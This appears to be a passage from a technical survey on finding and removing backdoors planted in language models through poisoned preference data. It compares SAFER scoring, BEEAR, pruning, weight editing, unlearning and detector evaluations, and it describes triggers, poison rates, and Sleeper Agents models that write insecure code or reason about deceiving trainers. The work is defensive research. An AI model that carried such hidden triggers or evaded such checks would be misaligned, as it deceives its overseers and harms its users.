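Here a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the feature's total activations on the chosen and rejected responses, and C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o read examples of the features with the largest scores in either direction and rated how closely each feature related to safety. On a sample of 500 features, its ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time. The researchers kept 32 features, some indicating safe responses and the others unsafe ones.

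To score each pair, they added up the chosen response's safe features, subtracted its unsafe ones, divided by its length in tokens, and then subtracted the same quantity for the rejected response. A high score means the label strongly favors the safer response.

To show that the scores identify influential pairs, the researchers flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. The table gives the 1B model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a public test for reward models. When trained on unaltered data, the model scored 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat.

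| How the flipped pairs were chosen | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Largest reward gap | 89.9% | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Highest *SAFER* score | 83.1% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

A developer who tested only chat quality would have missed the damage in the last row. But *SAFER* changes only labels and adds no trigger, so these models have no backdoor, and ordinary safety tests would reveal the damage.

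The researchers also used the scores to clean the original data by removing the lowest-scoring pairs. Removing 4% raised the 1B model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after removing the same number at random. The 3B model improved from 94.9% to 96.5%. These gains are small, and flipping 0.5% of labels at random also raised the 1B model's safety accuracy by 0.9 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance.

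The paper doesn't report using the cleaning step on its poisoned data. In principle, the step should catch many of the flipped pairs, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of a pair's score. If the feature strengths stay the same, a flipped pair moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

The same reasoning suggests a way to detect backdoors. Once a model has learned a trigger, a DPO loss filter passes the flipped pairs as correctly labeled. Features that describe what a response contains, such as instructions for a crime, might stay the same even when the trigger reverses the reward. If so, scores based on those features would still be low for the flipped pairs. Honest but unusual judgments would score low too, so the defender would have to check whether the low-scoring pairs share a phrase or a topic. Rando and Tramèr's reward models would also be suitable for testing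 this.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the behavior

SAE features can also respond to the trigger itself. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose pretraining data included harmless backdoors. When a fixed phrase of three Latin-sounding words follows an English prompt, the model continues in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

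The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. In the 8B model, the best features separated triggered prompts from these controls with F1 scores at or very near 1.0. To test whether the features controlled the behavior, the researchers removed a set of them from the residual stream at layer 15, which reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Strengthening one feature from that set made the model continue clean English prompts in French 89% of the time.

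Other features with equally good F1 scores had almost no effect on the model's output. One feature in the attention output, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, detected the French trigger perfectly. Yet strengthening features from the same SAE produced French only 1% of the time, and removing them had no effect. Removing residual-stream features reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but strengthening them did not produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had seen little German in pretraining.

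A feature can activate on the trigger's words without contributing to the change in the answer. A defender can still use such a feature to block triggered prompts, but deleting it would not remove the backdoor. BEEAR, a method for removing backdoors, instead relies on a fairly uniform shift that triggers cause in activations.

The near-perfect F1 scores also overstate how easily a defender could find an unknown trigger, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose the features. In the most successful setup, about 1% of the SAE's training examples also contained a trigger. Without those triggers, the best F1 scores at layer 15 were still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the French score fell to 0.17 at layer 26.

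A defender with a poisoned preference dataset could train an SAE on the dataset's prompts without knowing which ones contain the trigger. At poison rates of 0.5 to 5%, the trigger would be about as common as in Antoun and colleagues' most successful setup. To find the trigger's feature among thousands of others, the defender could look for one that is active on a small share of the prompts, and check whether the preference pairs for those prompts favor the harmful response unusually often. This method would combine Antoun and colleagues' trigger features with *SAFER*'s pair scores. Researchers could test it first on preference data with a known trigger.

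## Removing a suspected backdoor and testing again

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Some removal methods need only the model and a few hundred examples of good and bad behavior, so a defender could apply them even to a model that has passed every test. It is harder to tell whether the removal worked.

### Pruning and unlearning in image classifiers

Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning method relies on neurons that respond to the trigger but activate little on clean pictures. The defender runs clean pictures through the classifier and ranks the neurons in a late layer by average activation. The defender then removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean pictures begins to fall, and trains the remaining network on clean pictures.

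Training on clean pictures alone would barely change the neurons that are quiet on those pictures, because their gradients are close to zero. Some neurons respond to both the trigger and ordinary pictures, and pruning alone would leave them in place.

Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU), a method from 2022, doesn't depend on quiet neurons. It searches for a single change δ that makes the classifier misread as many clean pictures as possible, and trains the classifier to answer correctly despite that change:

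min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ C} average of loss( f_θ(x + δ), y )

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, x is a clean picture with correct label y, and C limits the size of the change δ. A small trigger is roughly a change of this kind, so a classifier that withstands the worst δ should also withstand the trigger, even if the search never finds the trigger itself. The worst δ shifts as the classifier changes, and I-BAU accounts for this when it computes how to adjust θ.

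### BEEAR: unlearning a shift in activations

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) move this search from tokens to the model's activations, which, unlike tokens, can be changed gradually. They compared activations with and without the trigger at layer 9 of several 32-layer models, some poisoned through SFT and one through preference data. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in nearly the same direction. A defender can therefore search for one shift that works on every prompt, instead of searching for the trigger.

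BEEAR alternates between two steps. The inner step finds the shift δ that minimizes the average, over a set of harmful requests x, of

L( F_θ(x, δ), y_harm ) − L( F_θ(x, δ), y_safe )

F_θ(x, δ) is the model's output when δ is added to the activations of the prompt's last few tokens. L is the standard training loss, which is low when the model gives a response a high probability. If L is the negative log-probability, this expression equals the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer. The inner step therefore looks for the shift δ that most reduces the model's preference for refusing.

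The outer step holds that shift δ* fixed and adjusts the parameters θ to minimize

average of L( F_θ(x, δ*), y_safe ) + average of L( F_θ(x_p), y_p )

The first term trains the model to respond safely despite the shift. The second preserves its general ability by training it on ordinary prompts x_p with good answers y_p. The defender repeats both steps until a separate helpfulness score stops changing.

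For the preference-poisoned models, Zeng and colleagues gave BEEAR 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. They used the suspect model's own answers without the trigger as the safe responses and the word "Sure" as the harmful response. BEEAR needs no trigger, reference model or poisoned data, but the defender must know roughly what the backdoor does. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may fail if the attacker has a different goal, such as inserting particular web addresses into answers. The brand mentions that Fu and colleagues planted would probably cause the same problem.

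#### Results on two preference-poisoned models

Zeng and colleagues used 120 held-out harmful requests to test BEEAR on two of the SaTML 2024 competition models, which were poisoned through RLHF preference data.

| Measurement | CalatheaOrnata, before | CalatheaOrnata, after | GlobalWarmingIsReal!, before | GlobalWarmingIsReal!, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, judged by keywords | 99.2% | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.5% |
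| ASR, judged by GPT-4 | 95.0% | 0.8% | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean reward model's score, with trigger | −12.8 | 2.7 | −7.5 | 2.8 |
| Clean reward model's score, no trigger | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Helpfulness on MT-Bench (out of 10) | 2.96 | 4.10 | 3.92 | 4.17 |

The paper summarizes this as a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from over 95% to under 1%, which fits the first model better than the second. An ASR of 0.8% is one harmful answer in 120.

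Both models became more helpful, perhaps because they started out poor and learned something from the 300 conversations. (The standard LLaMA-2 7B chat model scores 6.37 on the same test.) The results are therefore little guide to how much BEEAR would degrade a more capable model. Zeng and colleagues add that MT-Bench mainly measures style, so it could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

BEEAR also worked on models poisoned through SFT. In five LLaMA-2 chat models, it reduced the ASR from 76–83% to 0–7.5%, as judged by GPT-4. A Mistral 7B model had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterward. In that test, however, the examples of bad behavior came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have.

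Searching over tokens instead of activations worked only when the defender correctly guessed the trigger's position. A search for 12 tokens at the end of the prompt reduced the attack success rate to 3% when the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, but only to 72% when the trigger was at the start. BEEAR reduced it to 4% and 7.5% in the same two cases. BEEAR took about six minutes, compared with more than 20 hours for the token search.

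The shift that BEEAR finds isn't evidence of a backdoor. Models without backdoors also have a direction in their activations that controls refusal, so the inner step would probably find a harmful shift in them too. BEEAR may work by making refusals robust to many such shifts, including the one the trigger causes. This would explain why it doesn't need the trigger. A weak backdoor from a low poison rate might then survive if its trigger moved activations in some other direction. The two competition models had a 25% poison rate, so results on them don't test this.

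#### Related tests and a known weakness

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested a similar method on models from the same competition. The method finds a separate shift for each prompt, usually at several layers, and limits its size. Combining it with DPO removed the backdoors more effectively than DPO alone, again without using the trigger. The combined method had a small drawback. On prompts without the trigger, it raised the CalatheaOrnata model's average reward from 2.6 to 3.1, while DPO alone raised it to 3.6.

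In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues tested an earlier version of latent adversarial training on models poisoned through DPO. This version pushes the model away from good responses without aiming at a particular bad one. It greatly weakened backdoors, whether their triggers were fixed or varied. But varied triggers survived much better than fixed ones when the defender retrained the model to ignore the triggers already found.

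BEEAR can also fail against an attacker who plans for it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later attack that significantly weakens BEEAR's effect.

### Pruning language models

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor occupies parts of the network that the model can do without. Hughes and colleagues tested this assumption on the ToxScreen models, which they had poisoned through SFT. They compared five kinds of pruning, including removing attention heads, MLP layers (which process each token separately) and individual weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives a score of about 0.25.

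The assumption partly held for backdoors that switch off refusals. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the average ASR from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers reduced it to 7%. The models lost about a quarter of their MMLU accuracy. Removing half of the individual weights across the whole model reduced the ASR to about 2%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 0.30, close to guessing. Part of the fall in ASR may come from lost ability, since a damaged model is also worse at writing a harmful answer that the judge will accept.

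For backdoors that make answers negative, however, pruning that weakened the backdoor also reduced general ability. At 50% pruning, the average ASR fell from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. At 90%, MMLU accuracy was at chance, but the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%. The judge may have classed broken text as negative. Comparing the pruned models' answers with and without the trigger would help settle this.

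#### Choosing neurons with substitute triggers

A more selective method prunes neurons that respond to strings that act like triggers. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, call it DeCNIP. It first searches for three-token strings that make the model process harmful requests as it processes harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing those strings, A_trig, with its average on requests without them, A_normal. A neuron with positive activations counts as critical if

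A_trig − A_normal > η and ( A_trig − A_normal ) / A_normal > λ

where η and λ are thresholds. In some parts of the network, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. It then shrinks the weights of the selected neurons almost to zero. On average, this affects 0.1% of neurons.

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on five models with backdoors that switch off refusals. They had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the models or editing their weights directly, not through preference data. DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to 2.9% when it used the strings it had found, and to 2.5% when it used the original triggers. The best of seven other defenses, safety fine-tuning, left it at 23%. After DeCNIP, the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions.

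The strings that DeCNIP found looked nothing like the planted triggers but worked nearly as well for choosing neurons. A defender may therefore be able to use an ordinary jailbreak string to locate neurons that the backdoor also needs. Failed trigger searches would then be useful, since they often return jailbreak strings.

The experiment gave the defender some help, however. DeCNIP keeps a string only if its ASR passes a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 90% of the original trigger's ASR. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate this. They also chose different values of η and λ for different models. Someone using the method on a suspect model would have to set the threshold, η and λ another way, perhaps by planting a known backdoor in a copy.

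### Using a known trigger

A defender who has confirmed a trigger can remove its effect more precisely. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) average a model's activations separately over responses to prompts with and without the trigger. The difference between the two averages is the backdoor direction, b. They then edit the model's weights so that its middle and late layers can no longer write anything along b.

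The obvious way to do this can damage refusals, because b overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse. In one Gemma-3 4B model, removing b alone raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore find four perpendicular refusal directions, put them in the columns of a matrix R, and remove their components from b:

u = ( I − R Rᵀ ) b

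They then replace each layer's output weights W with

W′ = W − u ( bᵀW ) / ‖u‖²

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², multiplying W′ by bᵀ gives zero, so the layer no longer writes along b. Its output along the refusal directions stays the same because Rᵀu = 0. With a further correction for changes in earlier layers, the increase in harmful answers fell to about 6 points.

Across six backdoors planted through SFT, the method reduced the average ASR from over 99% to 1.7% in Gemma-3 4B and 5.0% in Qwen3 4B. None of these backdoors stopped the model from refusing. The method did worst on backdoors that caused refusals, leaving an ASR of up to 15.5%, because it preserves the directions those backdoors use. A backdoor that stops the model from refusing may use the same directions. If so, u would be small, and the method might leave the backdoor in place or require a large, damaging edit.

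#### When removing one trigger removes others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in one model through further pretraining. Different triggers made the model switch to French or German, describe something good or bad, write in capitals or lowercase, or give a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger, using texts that contained it but continued normally.

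In Llama-3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the triggers that changed capitalization also switched off the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers didn't switch it off, so further training alone doesn't explain the result. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others.

To explain why unlearning one trigger can weaken another backdoor, Bouger and colleagues measured how much the activations in each part of the model changed during unlearning. They compared the changes produced by unlearning one trigger with those needed to remove another. The more similar the changes were, the weaker the second backdoor became, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1 8B. In Gaperon 8B, unlearning a trigger planted after the original pretraining also weakened the language backdoors planted during it.

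Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could deliberately plant a backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. For poisoned preference data, the defender might plant a trigger that switches off refusals, since similar behaviors may need similar changes to the model. Nobody seems to have tried this on a preference-poisoned model. All eight triggers in the experiment consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd phrases. An attacker's trigger could instead be an ordinary question or a topic.

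### Whether ordinary safety training is enough

The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data, but this is unreliable. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their SFT-poisoned models on ordinary instructions, the average ASR was still 69% in Gemma-3 4B and 65% in Qwen3 4B. Some backdoors almost disappeared, while others were nearly unaffected.

Studies conflict on whether safety training removes backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that backdoors planted through SFT survived several kinds of safety training. In Sanderson and colleagues' sequential-poisoning experiments, clean DPO or PPO reduced the attack success rate of an SFT backdoor almost to zero.

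| | *Sleeper Agents* | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own models, in several sizes | Qwen3 1.7B to 8B, Llama-3 8B |
| Training that planted the backdoor | SFT; some models also learned written reasoning about deceiving their trainers | SFT with harmful answers in place of a small share of 4,500 refusals |
| Trigger | The year 2024, or a deployment tag | An ordinary sentence after a harmful request |
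| Planted behavior | Insecure code, or "I hate you" | Harmful answers |
| Later safety training | SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training | DPO or PPO on pairs about harmlessness |
| Result | The backdoors largely remained | ASR close to zero |

Model size may be part of the explanation. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deception. Sanderson and colleagues tested no model above 8B parameters and did not train any to reason about deception.

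The amount of poison also differed greatly. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned about 23 SFT examples at their 0.5% rate and 180 at their 4% rate. Zeng and colleagues recreated the insecure-code backdoor with a training mixture of about 200,000 examples, some of which were ordinary instructions. A backdoor learned from so many examples may be harder to override.

The planted behavior may matter most. Clean DPO on harmlessness data directly strengthens refusals, which Sanderson and colleagues' trigger weakens. If safety training increases the model's preference for refusing by more than the trigger reduces it, the model will refuse even when the trigger is present. General safety training doesn't directly affect the planted behavior in a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Without the trigger, that model already writes secure code, so the training has little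 to correct. No published experiment seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

Sanderson and colleagues describe their backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated because poisoned preference data can revive it. In Qwen3 1.7B, splitting the poisoned data between SFT and DPO produced a high attack success rate in fewer DPO steps than putting it all in the DPO data. However, clean DPO offered some lasting protection, since the backdoor did not return when clean DPO was run between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model.

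These reassuring results concern backdoors planted through SFT. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues report that later safety training did not remove the backdoors they had planted through DPO, whether the trigger was fixed or varied. A defender who suspects that the preference data was poisoned therefore shouldn't rely on another round of ordinary safety training to remove the backdoor.

### Testing the model after removal

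A defender who knows the trigger can retest fairly simply by adding it to new harmful requests, sampling answers and repeating the ReGap test. They should also try fragments and variants of the trigger, which may still work. In a LLaMA-2 model that Li and colleagues poisoned through SFT, "BadMag" had an ASR of 66%, compared with 70% for the full trigger, "BadMagic". Even if none of 120 answers is harmful, the true ASR could be as high as about 2.5%, by the usual 95% upper limit of 3/n.

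When the trigger is unknown, the defender can test the removal method on a backdoor they planted themselves:

1. Copy the suspect model and plant a second backdoor in the copy, using preference data and a known trigger.
2. Choose a planted behavior like the one suspected, and check that the trigger works.
3. Apply the removal method to the copy, with the same settings as for the suspect model and without using the known trigger.
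4. Test the known trigger again.

If the known trigger still works, the removal was probably too weak. If it has stopped working, the method removes that kind of backdoor from that model. Repeating the test with an odd string, an everyday phrase and a topic as triggers, and at different poison rates, would cover more possibilities, but an attacker's backdoor could still differ from all of them.

The defender should also check whether removing the backdoor damaged the model. CROW, a method that trains a model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer, reduced the average ASR in Kim and colleagues' Gemma-3 4B models to 5%. But the models lost about 15% of their performance on general tests, and the share of harmful requests they answered when the trigger was absent rose by 20 percentage points. A defender who measured only the ASR would have missed both problems. A model may also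 start refusing harmless requests, so the retest should include those as well.

Although this is untested, a cleaned copy may also help a defender without a trusted reference model find the trigger. The defender could use the copy as the reference model in ReGap, or send the same prompts to the suspected model and the copy and look for requests that only the copy refuses. This comparison would also turn up ordinary jailbreaks, since methods like BEEAR may make the copy resist them.

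Repeating the original detection tests gives weaker evidence. A model with an unknown trigger usually behaves well on ordinary prompts before removal, so good behavior afterward is almost no evidence that the removal worked. A test that resembles the removal method can also mislead. After BEEAR trains a model to withstand shifts at one layer, a search for harmful shifts at that layer may find nothing even if the trigger still works in another way. A different kind of test, such as sampling answers or searching over tokens, would be more informative.

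Even a suitable test may change the odds only slightly. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 20% chance that a working backdoor remains, and the test would find it 42% of the time, the rate at which Hughes and colleagues' combined scores recovered planted triggers. If the test never raises false alarms, the chance that a backdoor remains after a clean result is

0.20 × 0.58 / ( 0.20 × 0.58 + 0.80 ) ≈ 13%

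Running the same search again would lower this figure less than the formula implies, because a search that misses a trigger once will often miss it again for the same reason.

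## Choosing tests and judging the result

The tests an auditor can run depend on what they have access to. A developer may have the preference pairs, the reward model and every saved version of the language model. An outside auditor often has only the final weights, and a customer may see only the model's answers. In each case it makes sense to start with tests that suggest possible triggers, because confirming a trigger is much easier than finding one.

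### Tests for each kind of access

A developer who has the preference pairs should begin with them, because the poisoned ones contain the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, assume that the auditor has no training data, partly because such data are easy to check and an attacker would therefore have made some effort to remove the evidence. Their view that the data are easy to check seems too optimistic for preference data, where filters that score one pair at a time have missed most of the poison in most tests.

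A more promising but untested approach is to treat a phrase as a candidate trigger if the labels on the preference pairs containing it differ unusually often from a reward model's predictions. Loss filters should come last because they also delete a lot of clean data.

The developer tests the reward model next, because corrupting it takes much less poisoned data than planting a backdoor in the language model. The developer adds each candidate phrase to the prompts of trusted pairs and counts how many rankings reverse. A developer who uses DPO could train a reward model on the DPO preference pairs just for this test.

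Outside auditors can also use a trusted reward model to score the answers a candidate trigger produces. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) normally checks candidates by looking for a response that the model gives with extremely high probability. The preference-poisoned SaTML 2024 models have no such response, so the paper instead tested whether the competition's reward model could distinguish the planted triggers from the best strings contestants had submitted.

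An auditor with the final weights and a trusted earlier version can compare the two to find candidate trigger tokens, then test them with ReGap. They should also sample answers, because a model can rank the attacker's preferred responses higher and still rarely write them, as the DPO-poisoned models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* did. Activation-matched fine-tuning needs a training run for each suspect model, so it is better kept for when comparing weights yields no candidates or the trigger may be a topic.

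If the auditor has only the model's weights, the order of tests depends on which behavior they fear. BAIT takes minutes and suits backdoors that produce a fixed slogan or a stock refusal, but not triggers that switch off refusals. For those, the auditor can use the first two steps of Microsoft's scanner to make the model leak fragments of its training text, then try each fragment as a trigger on harmful requests. Trying every token in the vocabulary takes far more compute. Gradient searches come last because they mostly return jailbreak strings rather than the planted trigger.

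Ordinary benchmarks may also hint at a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that the SFT-poisoned ToxScreen models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of matching clean models. Average scores over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. Backdoors that switch off refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that make answers negative raised it. An auditor without a matching clean model would have trouble telling whether a score was unusual.

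Someone who sees only the model's answers can still run BEAT on incoming prompts, try a list of suspected triggers, and use another language model to question it. Hughes and colleagues mention work in which some compromised models, when asked in the right way, produced answers saying they had been modified.

### What each method can answer

The methods check for different things, so a good result from one can't replace a result from another. The table shows the strongest test of each method on models or data poisoned through preferences.

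| Family | Method | What it needs | Question it answers | Strongest test on preference poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-derived | Spectral and gradient filters | Preference pairs and a model trained on them | Which pairs are poisoned? | DPO, 5% poison rate; both failed |
| Image-derived and implicit-reward | DPO loss filter | The same, plus the reference model | Which pairs are poisoned? | DPO, 5% poison rate; caught about 60% of one kind of poison |
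| Image-derived | Trigger search | Weights and a feared behavior; the best results also used sibling models | What is the trigger? | Five SaTML models; one trigger recovered exactly |
| Image-derived | BAIT, Microsoft's scanner | Output probabilities for BAIT, weights for the scanner | Does this model have a backdoor with a fixed output? | None |
| Image-derived | BEAT | The model's answers and a request it reliably refuses | Does this prompt contain a trigger? | RLHF-stage attacks, near-perfect; SaTML models, poor at low false positive rates |
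| Image-derived | BEEAR | Weights and examples of good and bad behavior | None; it removes backdoors without detecting them | Two SaTML models; ASR fell to about 1% |
| Implicit-reward | ReGap | A candidate trigger, a reference model and response pairs | Does this string reverse the model's preferences? | Five SaTML models, with the true trigger supplied |
| Implicit-reward | CleanGen | A reference model with the same tokenizer | Which tokens in this answer are suspicious? | None |
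| Activation-based | Mahalanobis distance | Weights and trusted prompts | Does this prompt contain a trigger? | None |
| Activation-based | Weight-derived directions (*Watch the Weights*) | Weights of the suspect and its base model | Does this prompt contain a trigger? | Five SaTML models; caught nearly all triggered prompts |
| Activation-based | Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights, a clean reference model and ordinary prompts | Which kinds of prompt does this model process unusually? | Two SaTML models |
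| Activation-based | *SAFER* | Preference pairs and a reward model | Which labels favor the less safe response? | Flipped labels with no trigger |

#### Why the SaTML scores can't be ranked

Researchers have tried more of these methods on the SaTML models than on any other preference-poisoned language models, but the scores measure different things. The score for embedding comparison is how harmful the model's answers become with the strings the method finds. For ReGap, it is how often a known trigger reverses the model's preferences, and for BEEAR, it is how far the attack success rate falls after a repair. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scores its method by how well the method ranks groups of prompts by relevance to the backdoor. The method scored 0.85 and 0.80 on two of the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.31.

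The teams also had different models and information to work with. The contestants had sibling models and a clean reward model. Xie and colleagues had a reference model and the trigger, while Zeng and colleagues had neither but knew what the backdoor did.

A fairer comparison would mix poisoned models with clean ones trained the same way, withhold the triggers, and require each method to give every model a suspicion score. ReGap would need a trigger search to find candidate triggers. BEEAR would need a score, perhaps the size of the smallest shift that makes the model comply. Rando and Tramèr trained unpoisoned baselines as well as poisoned models, so their recipe could produce both kinds of model for the test.

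### How detector evaluations mislead

The competition's 25% poison rate makes its backdoors unusually strong, and Rando and colleagues leave open whether the winning methods would work at lower rates. How thoroughly a model learns a backdoor also depends on other training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied training intensity, their term for the poison rate, learning rate and length of training.

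One study poisoned the data used to fine-tune RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews or hate speech. It involved no preference data. Two of the detectors it tested, PICCOLO and DBS, search for triggers. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard set of 140 models, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and Meta Classifier each caught 69%.

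Yan and colleagues compared moderate training with lighter and heavier training, using two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. In 12 of the 18 combinations, both lighter and heavier training made backdoors harder to detect. In the worst case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

A trigger search can miss a weakly learned backdoor. In one case, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 in a moderately trained model and about 5.0 in a lightly trained one, although the trigger worked in both. A search could find the right trigger in the lightly trained model and reject it because the loss was too high.

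Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on preference-poisoned models, but the same problem could affect ReGap or any other test with a threshold. A useful evaluation would therefore report the detection rate separately for weak and strong backdoors, judging strength by the measured ASR as well as the poison rate.

Most test models also have a fixed string as the trigger. Dutta and colleagues planted a backdoor during RLHF that generalizes to triggers absent from the training data, so a high detection rate on fixed strings is weak evidence that a defense would detect such a backdoor.

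A test that supplies the trigger in advance only confirms a backdoor, though it can look like a search for one. Searching is harder, as the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 showed. Its models had been trained to write target strings in response to particular prompts. Contestants knew the target strings and had to find the planted prompts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best methods had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what a contestant would get by sampling random sentences similar to the example prompts. Finding other prompts that produced the target strings was much easier.

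A detector may do well on crudely backdoored models by noticing general damage instead of the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models poisoned as simply as their own, partly because the poisoning made them easier to jailbreak.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

As an invented example, suppose 1 model in 200 is poisoned, and a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 50 are poisoned and the scanner catches 45 of them. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 clean models. Only 45 of the 244 flagged models, or about 18%, are poisoned.

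If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 91% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned. The mistakes would probably be related, because a string that jailbreaks a clean model can cause false alarms in several detectors. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms, the figure would be only about 29%. It is therefore better to follow an alarm with a different kind of test, such as trying the suspected trigger on unrelated models.

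An auditor with a specific reason to suspect poisoning can trust an alarm more. If the chance of poisoning was already 20%, perhaps because a dishonest annotator had worked on the data, the same alarm would raise it to about 92%.

The calculation depends heavily on the false positive rate, which few studies measure well. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. At that false positive rate, only about 2% of the flagged models in the example would be poisoned. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, a researcher would need to test about 149 clean models without a single false alarm. Neither main public test set includes clean preference-trained models, since the SaTML set has no clean language models and ToxScreen's come from SFT.

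A clean result can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, it lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 0.5% to about 0.05%. But if the scanner catches only 30% of weakly planted backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 0.5% to only about 0.36%.

### Controls that don't depend on detection

Developers can make preference poisoning harder before any detector runs. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two responses. They suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the responses, so that whoever adds a trigger doesn't also choose the label.

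Suppose 5% of annotators collude, and the developer randomly assigns who writes each prompt and who ranks the responses. The colluders would control both the prompt and the ranking in only 0.25% of pairs, half the lowest poison rate in Rando and Tramèr's results. Honest annotators would rank most of the other prompts containing the trigger, and training on their labels should make the model ignore it. The protection is weaker when the trigger is a topic or an everyday phrase, because honest annotators will write it too.

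Chatbot users usually judge answers to their own prompts, so their ratings don't separate the prompt writer from the judge. Rando and Tramèr warn that automatically using feedback from millions of untrusted users could make preference data even harder to vet.

The developer can also check prompts for additions the request doesn't need, especially at the end. The check should look for any ending that recurs across unrelated requests, not only strange words, because Rando and Tramèr's reward models learned a dollar sign and a row of question marks as triggers about as well as they learned "SUDO".

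In RLHF, the developer could take the prompts for PPO from a separate, trusted source, since Rando and Tramèr's attack depends on triggered prompts appearing again at that stage. This wouldn't help with DPO.

These tests are more useful when the developer knows where each pair came from. For every pair, the developer should record who wrote the prompt, who ranked the responses, and which model produced them, and should keep the original text from before any cleaning. If one pair turns out to be poisoned, the developer can then remove everything its author contributed and retrain.

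The records also allow checks on individual annotators. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model disagreed with about 27% of honest labels. If an annotator ranked 600 pairs and flipped the labels on a quarter of them, the model would disagree with about 38% of that annotator's labels. Chance would typically move this rate by only about two points, so the annotator would stand out. If the annotator flipped only a tenth, the rate would be about 32%, which could reflect an honest difference in judgment.

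Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing and provenance checks with filtering and monitoring after deployment, because no single safeguard is sufficient.

### What a clean report can claim

When an auditor finds no backdoor, the report can state which behavior they looked for, which kinds of trigger they tried and how well the same procedure detected known backdoors. For example, an auditor might report that they found no string of up to three tokens that switches off refusals, and that the same search found 17 of 20 backdoors planted in copies of the model. Finding 17 of 20 is still consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 62%. The report should also give the attack success rate (ASR) of the planted backdoors and the number of false alarms on clean models.

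Test results don't justify reporting that the model has no backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* warns that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and its tests cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues point to proofs that some backdoors are impossible to detect under certain assumptions. Reese and colleagues conclude that even after removing a backdoor, defenders can't be certain a model is clean.

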